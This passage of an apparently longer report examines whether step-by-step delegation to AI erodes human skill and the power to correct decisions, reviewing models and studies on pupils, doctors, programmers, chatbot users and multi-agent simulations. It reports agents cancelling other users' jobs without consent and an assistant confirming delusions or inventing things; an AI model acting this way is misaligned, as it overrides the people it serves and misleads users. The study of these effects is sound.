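| 0 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 1.64 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 5.13 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 1.28 | 0.05 |
| 10.94 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 2.73 | 0.11 |

The unaided learner's total loss is ln(s/0.4), which never exceeds 0.92. Full delegation to the stronger AI adds a loss of only 0.01 per time unit, but this continues forever, so its total becomes larger after about 90 time units. The unaided learner does better work from time 10.9 onward, but needs about another 80 time units to make up for the slow start.

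Which path is better therefore depends on how far ahead we look. But once we choose a period, or a rate for discounting later losses, each path has a single score, so the ranking can't form a cycle.

Each step looks like an improvement because it involves a different comparison. While the AI is better than the learner, raising the delegation level always lowers the present loss *at the learner's current skill*. Huang and Vishnoi include a made-up dataset only to show how to fit the model, but it also illustrates how little this guarantees. The AI's skill in the dataset is 0.8. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

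| Period | Tasks delegated | Learner's skill | Loss if the learner did everything | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.68 | 0.102 | 0.087 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.64 | 0.130 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 38% | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.114 |

In every period, delegating beats working alone, and delegating more than in the period before beats going back to the earlier level. Yet the results get worse each time. The learner is like the country that had to keep up with its rivals, except that the learner's own earlier choices have made it less attractive to keep delegation at the same level. So none of these steps is an improvement of the kind that claim 2 requires.

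In the earlier example, with an AI skill of 0.5, claim 3 fails instead. Over the first two time units the learner's loss falls from 0.33 to 0.29, so their results are improving, although an unaided learner would have reached about 0.14 by then. The loss later rises for a while before settling at 0.25, which is still lower than at the start. The final state is worse than the one the learner could have reached without AI, but claim 3 requires it to be worse than the first state, and it isn't. A cycle seems to appear only if we compare each early moment with the one before it and then compare the last moment with the path without AI.

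Even if the final state really is worse than the first, the path to it may be better than never adopting AI. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) model a worker whose output depends on skill and AI use, and rank whole paths by total output, with later output counting for less. In a simple case of their model, a skilled worker produces 1 unit a year without AI. Suppose AI that handles routine work raises this to 1.11 at first, but the worker's skill then declines until output settles at 0.98. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the discounted total is about 10.16 with AI and 10 without it, so adopting AI is better overall even though yearly output ends up lower.

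Caosun and Aral use "trap" only for cases where the worker's whole path is worse than it would have been without AI. This can't happen in their basic model if the worker chooses how much AI to use and cares only about output, because the worker could always choose none. It can happen if a manager with a shorter horizon chooses instead. In one example, a manager who expects to stay for three years makes the worker use nearly twice as much AI as a worker planning a ten-year career would choose.

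Circumstances can also change along the way. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a large population in which people copy whoever seems to be doing well. A population of experts, whose unaided work is worth 1, takes up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. But once everyone relies on AI, people who go back to working without it start with almost no skill, and most may give up before their results persuade anyone to follow. With one set of parameters, the population returns to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32.

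Suppose that value is normally 0.6, and a period of low prices raises it to 1.1 for long enough that everyone switches. When prices return to normal, people can be stuck at 0.6, which is worse than the 1 they started with, even though each person had a good reason to switch. But this isn't a series of improvements, because the return to normal prices was a change for the worse.

### If AI stays better than any unaided person

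The theorem about later losses depends on the unaided learner overtaking the AI. Huang and Vishnoi guarantee this by letting human skill approach 1 while holding AI skill fixed below 1. If no unaided person could get beyond 0.8 and the AI's skill was 0.9, full delegation would always have a loss of 0.01, while an unaided person's loss would never fall below 0.04. The learner who delegated would still lose all their skill, but their results would never be worse than if they had worked unaided.

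Huang and Vishnoi also consider a variant in which the AI improves. They emphasise that this can push more learners into the low-skill outcome, because the boundary drops while they are still learning. But the AI's improvement also weakens the case that these learners are worse off. The AI's distance from perfection eventually shrinks exponentially, whereas an unaided learner's shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, so the AI ends up permanently ahead. If the AI starts at 0.5 and improves at a rate r, the total loss from delegating everything is 0.193/r, which is less than the unaided learner's 0.92 whenever r is above about 0.21. A learner who delegates everything to such an AI loses all their skill but gets better results overall.

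Caosun and Aral likewise find that full automation is better in the long run if the AI alone produces more than the worker ever could. They add that workers may value skill for reasons an employer ignores, such as being able to change jobs or to understand things for themselves. Suppose a worker can produce at most 1 unit and the AI produces 1.2. Full automation then leaves the worker worse off in the long run only if the skill is worth more than 0.2 units to them.

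Skill raises the same question as correction power in S10. If AI continues to outperform people, losing skill can be bad only if skill matters apart from its effect on results, or if the measure of results leaves something out. People who can no longer do a task may also be unable to tell whether the AI is doing it well, but the model assumes an outside evaluator who always can.

### How much depends on the assumptions

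Huang and Vishnoi chose their equations partly because the equations are easy to analyse. They also tried alternatives, such as including several skills, noisy feedback or mistaken beliefs about the AI. These moved the boundary, but there were still two long-run outcomes, though for some alternatives the evidence comes only from simulations. The low-skill outcome is less severe if learners also pick up skill from the AI's work. When this effect is as strong as forgetting, a learner who delegates everything ends up with half the AI's skill instead of none.

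Models with other assumptions also include loss of skill, but not all have a point of no return. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), AI help directly replaces effort, and more help shifts the long-run distribution of skill downwards, which doesn't require a sharp boundary between two outcomes. Caosun and Aral's model has two outcomes only under certain conditions. When AI rewards skill, workers in their model use AI less as their skill fades, which lets the skill recover, and everyone with the same potential ends up at the same level.

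The numbers above don't describe any real person, because nobody has fitted the equations to data, and a time unit could be a week or a decade. The model also leaves out other people, who might teach the learner, check their work or compete with them. Applying the model to a society would mean treating one person's loss of skill as a stand-in for everyone's loss of the power to correct decisions, but people can lose that power through a change in the law while keeping their skills.

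Huang and Vishnoi explain how to test the model. Researchers would regularly give learners tasks to do without AI, chosen at random because learners may keep only the easy ones for themselves. It would be evidence against the idea of a boundary if early reliance on AI made no difference to later skill among people who started out equally able, or if stronger AI did not lower the level of delegation at which skill begins to collapse.

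## Experiments and usage data on repeated delegation

Researchers can test the skill-loss model by letting people work with AI for a while and then taking it away, as they have done with school pupils and doctors. Other studies have tracked what programmers produce, how people use chatbots and how well AI agents serve groups. This work bears on two factual assumptions behind the delegation series: that each handover improves results, and that people who have delegated a lot end up worse off.

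### Practising with AI, then working without it

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues report a field experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school pupils. One group practised maths without AI. A second could use "GPT Base", which worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. A third could use "GPT Tutor", which gave hints without giving away the answer, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. The sessions covered about 15% of the maths curriculum, and the pupils later took a test without AI.

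Pupils with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% lower on the test. Pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have approved of both tools and couldn't have told which one would lead to lower test scores.

The experiment compared pupils with each other, not with their own earlier performance. Those who used GPT Base may well have known more maths after the lessons than before, so the result doesn't directly support claim 3. The experiment also covered only a small part of one subject and doesn't show what happens to people who rely on AI more each year.

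AI help can also improve unaided work. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested 274 people on four areas of maths. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received none. No help is an easier baseline to beat, but the result suggests that the harm in the Turkish experiment came from letting AI do the exercises, not from AI explanations themselves.

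Programming may follow the Turkish pattern. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, a second paper on their model, cite studies of writing, programming and maths in which people did better with AI but later, without it, remembered less or did worse on a test. They add that the effects vary between users. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that, among roughly 160,000 programmers, the less experienced used AI most but the productivity gains went to the experienced. If inexperienced programmers also lose practice this way, the people who delegate most are the ones for whom delegating is riskiest in the model.

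### What happens to doctors' skills

Medicine provides some of the best evidence that a first handover can be an improvement. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two people read each scan, or to screening with AI support. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common, so the readers weren't finding some cancers but missing others. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

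Other handovers have done less well. In an independent test, one hospital model for predicting sepsis could tell a patient with sepsis from one without only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a trial with written cases, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that may be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. If that held in real clinics, the gains from delegation wouldn't come in equal steps of five points, because handing over a little would add almost nothing and most of the gain would come from handing over everything.

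The evidence on lost skill comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. According to Sánchez, AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen raised this share from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial with 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another with 1,058.

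Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked instead at colonoscopies done *without* AI at four Polish centres, before and after doctors began using AI for some of their patients. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers, quoted in The Hospitalist, had expected a small effect at most.

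A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. The rate also fell more at centres where it had started higher. This could be because better doctors had more skill to lose, or because unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway.

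In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
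|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found only one significant change, the rise among less experienced doctors while they had AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change in that group.

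The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided rate fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may therefore be temporary. This would fit the skill-loss model, in which a learner who stops delegating starts learning again. But they also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't decline after doctors began using AI. One study so far supports the possibility of a lasting loss of skill among doctors, and two did not find one.

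Even if the Polish result is right, it doesn't show that patients were worse off overall. Suppose AI raises a detection rate of 28.4% by a factor of 1.3, the estimate from the first randomised trial, to about 37%. A centre whose unaided rate has dropped to 22.4% will still find more adenomas than before if fewer than about 59% of its examinations take place without AI. This assumes that the doctors' loss of skill doesn't reduce what they find with AI, and some studies of everyday practice have found little benefit from AI. But the calculation explains why a hospital could reasonably keep using AI. The lost skill matters mainly if the AI fails or someone withdraws it, and correction power is insurance against those cases.

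### More code than software

Programmers have gone further than doctors in delegating work, and their tools record what they produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who might have been using AI privately.

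Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180%. Developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose by varying amounts, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any store. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether users hadn't found them yet.

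The developers chose when to adopt AI, so some of the increase may reflect people starting ambitious projects. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised company trials with 4,867 developers and also found an increase. Autocomplete, the oldest type of tool, raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

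Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one can do little to make up for a lack of the other. If the two count equally and both start at 1, output is

(½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3),

where x is the output of the previous stage and h is human effort. Doubling x raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of x raises it by no more than 26%.

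Under the same formula, one handover can make the next more attractive. At the start, doubling h, for example with AI that shared the checking, would add only 21% to output. Once AI has made code almost unlimited, doubling h would nearly double output. So a firm that has handed over the writing of code has a much stronger reason to hand over the checking too, even if nothing about the checking has changed.

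### A firm that handed over most of its code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company that handed over much of its checking. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of code changes they completed. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, developers active in a given month proposed an average of 44.3 changes, up from 21.2, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

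Not all of this increase was due to AI. When He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, the gain from using AI was about 1.5-fold. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18% for adopting AI, neither significant at the 5% level. The changes themselves became larger, so developers hadn't reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The number of changes across the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The next table gives the human share and what it implies for every 100 changes the company used to handle.

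| Proposed changes | Share before | Share at the end | Number before | Number at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |
| Someone reviewed them | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Someone reviewed them and commented | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Nobody reviewed them | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but nine times as many went through without human review. The company's oversight grew by the first measure but shrank by the second. The second seems more important for correction power, because people can't contest a decision that no one has looked at.

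So far this doesn't seem to have harmed the company. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of repairs. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures could miss defects that surface late and code that has become hard to maintain. The figures would look the same if much of the human review had been unnecessary or if the harm was still to come.

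The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, and reports more mixed results. People typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. A minority of very productive contributors may therefore account for it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on every kind of change, including those with no trace of AI.

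### Conversations that users like

A company can count its unreviewed changes, but someone who lets a chatbot decide what to say to their partner may have no record of what they are giving up. *Who's in Charge?* used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's picture of reality and ones in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions.

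Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed a delusion or made something up, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. There were signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of all conversations, and that a user had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message the AI had written and regretting it, in 0.018%. These last two figures are probably too low, since few people go back to tell a chatbot about their regrets.

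The researchers looked for a trend by classifying over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. The increase may also reflect a change in who leaves ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems. The data can't show that any one person was relying on AI more than before.

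Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief were still rated above average, but those in which users had acted against their own values got far fewer thumbs-up than average. Users apparently gave lower ratings when they noticed the harm, and someone with a false belief usually hasn't noticed it. The ratings are therefore good evidence that a handover can seem better at the time, but not that it is better.

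The classification was also fairly rough. On a four-level scale from none to severe, the AI's rating was within one level of a human judge's over 95% of the time, so it could often have rated a mild case as moderate. The researchers also don't count losing a skill as disempowerment unless people need the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. By that standard, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS hasn't been disempowered, and it isn't clear whether the Polish doctors have been.

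### One agent each, or one for everyone

Delegation can also go wrong between people when their AI agents compete for the same thing. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 simulated scenarios in which several users had to share a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either one agent acted for everyone, or each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The table shows results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second.

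| Setting and measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible result | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Queue for code changes: share of the best possible result | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the single agent met a particular user's request about twice as often. The results were poor partly because agents in large groups left the work to others. In the computing scenarios, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen.

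Some agents had the opposite fault. Those running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually had a higher group total than other runs of the same scenario, although the users whose jobs were cancelled would probably not consider those runs better.

Separate agents don't always do worse. With three added instructions, such as not to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, the separate Opus 5 agents in the clinic succeeded 95% of the time, more often than the single agent had without them. Paliskara and colleagues compared two ways of delegating everything and never had people do the work themselves. They also didn't test whether one user would gain by getting a separate agent while the others shared one, so we can't tell whether these groups resemble the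 ten organisations that each gain by delegating but collectively lose.

### Which "better" the studies measured

The word "better" means something different in each of these studies, and most of the meanings are narrower than claim 2 requires.

| Source | What counted as better | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | More correct answers now; a higher unaided score later | Pupils without AI |
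| Budzyń and colleagues | More adenomas found without AI | The same centres earlier |
| Pedersen and colleagues | More polyps found, with and without AI | The same doctors earlier |
| Demirer and colleagues | More code, more releases, more use | Similar developers a year earlier |
| He and colleagues | More changes, few of them undone | The same developers earlier |
| *Who's in Charge?* | The user's rating of a conversation | Other rated conversations |
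| Paliskara and colleagues | A better result for the group | One agent for everyone |

Better practice results and high ratings are cases of "better for now". The company's target was "better for whoever decides", since it left out the reviewers and customers. Finding more cancers is closer to "better all things considered" because it matters to the people affected, but patients may also care whether anyone can explain a result or correct a mistake, which the trials didn't measure.

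None of the studies observed a whole series either. Most compared two levels of delegation, and in the Norwegian clinics the AI was either on or off. He and colleagues came closest, observing AI's share of one kind of work rise from almost nothing to about 90%. But although the company's developers delegated nearly all the writing, the company could have brought back human review at any time. In the delegation series, the amount delegated and the power to undo the delegation change together.

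If researchers can end an experiment and give people their decisions back, those people still have some correction power and are not in S10. No ethics committee should approve an experiment that nobody can end. Trials are therefore least able to test the last handover, on which claims 2 and 3 both depend.

Even if someone recorded decision quality and correction power at all eleven stages, filling the table of states with real numbers, people could still disagree about how much of one is worth how much of the other. Researchers could at least ask those affected to compare each stage with the one before it, and the last with the first. The closest thing here to such a comparison is a thumbs-up, which users gave to a single conversation without comparing it with anything.
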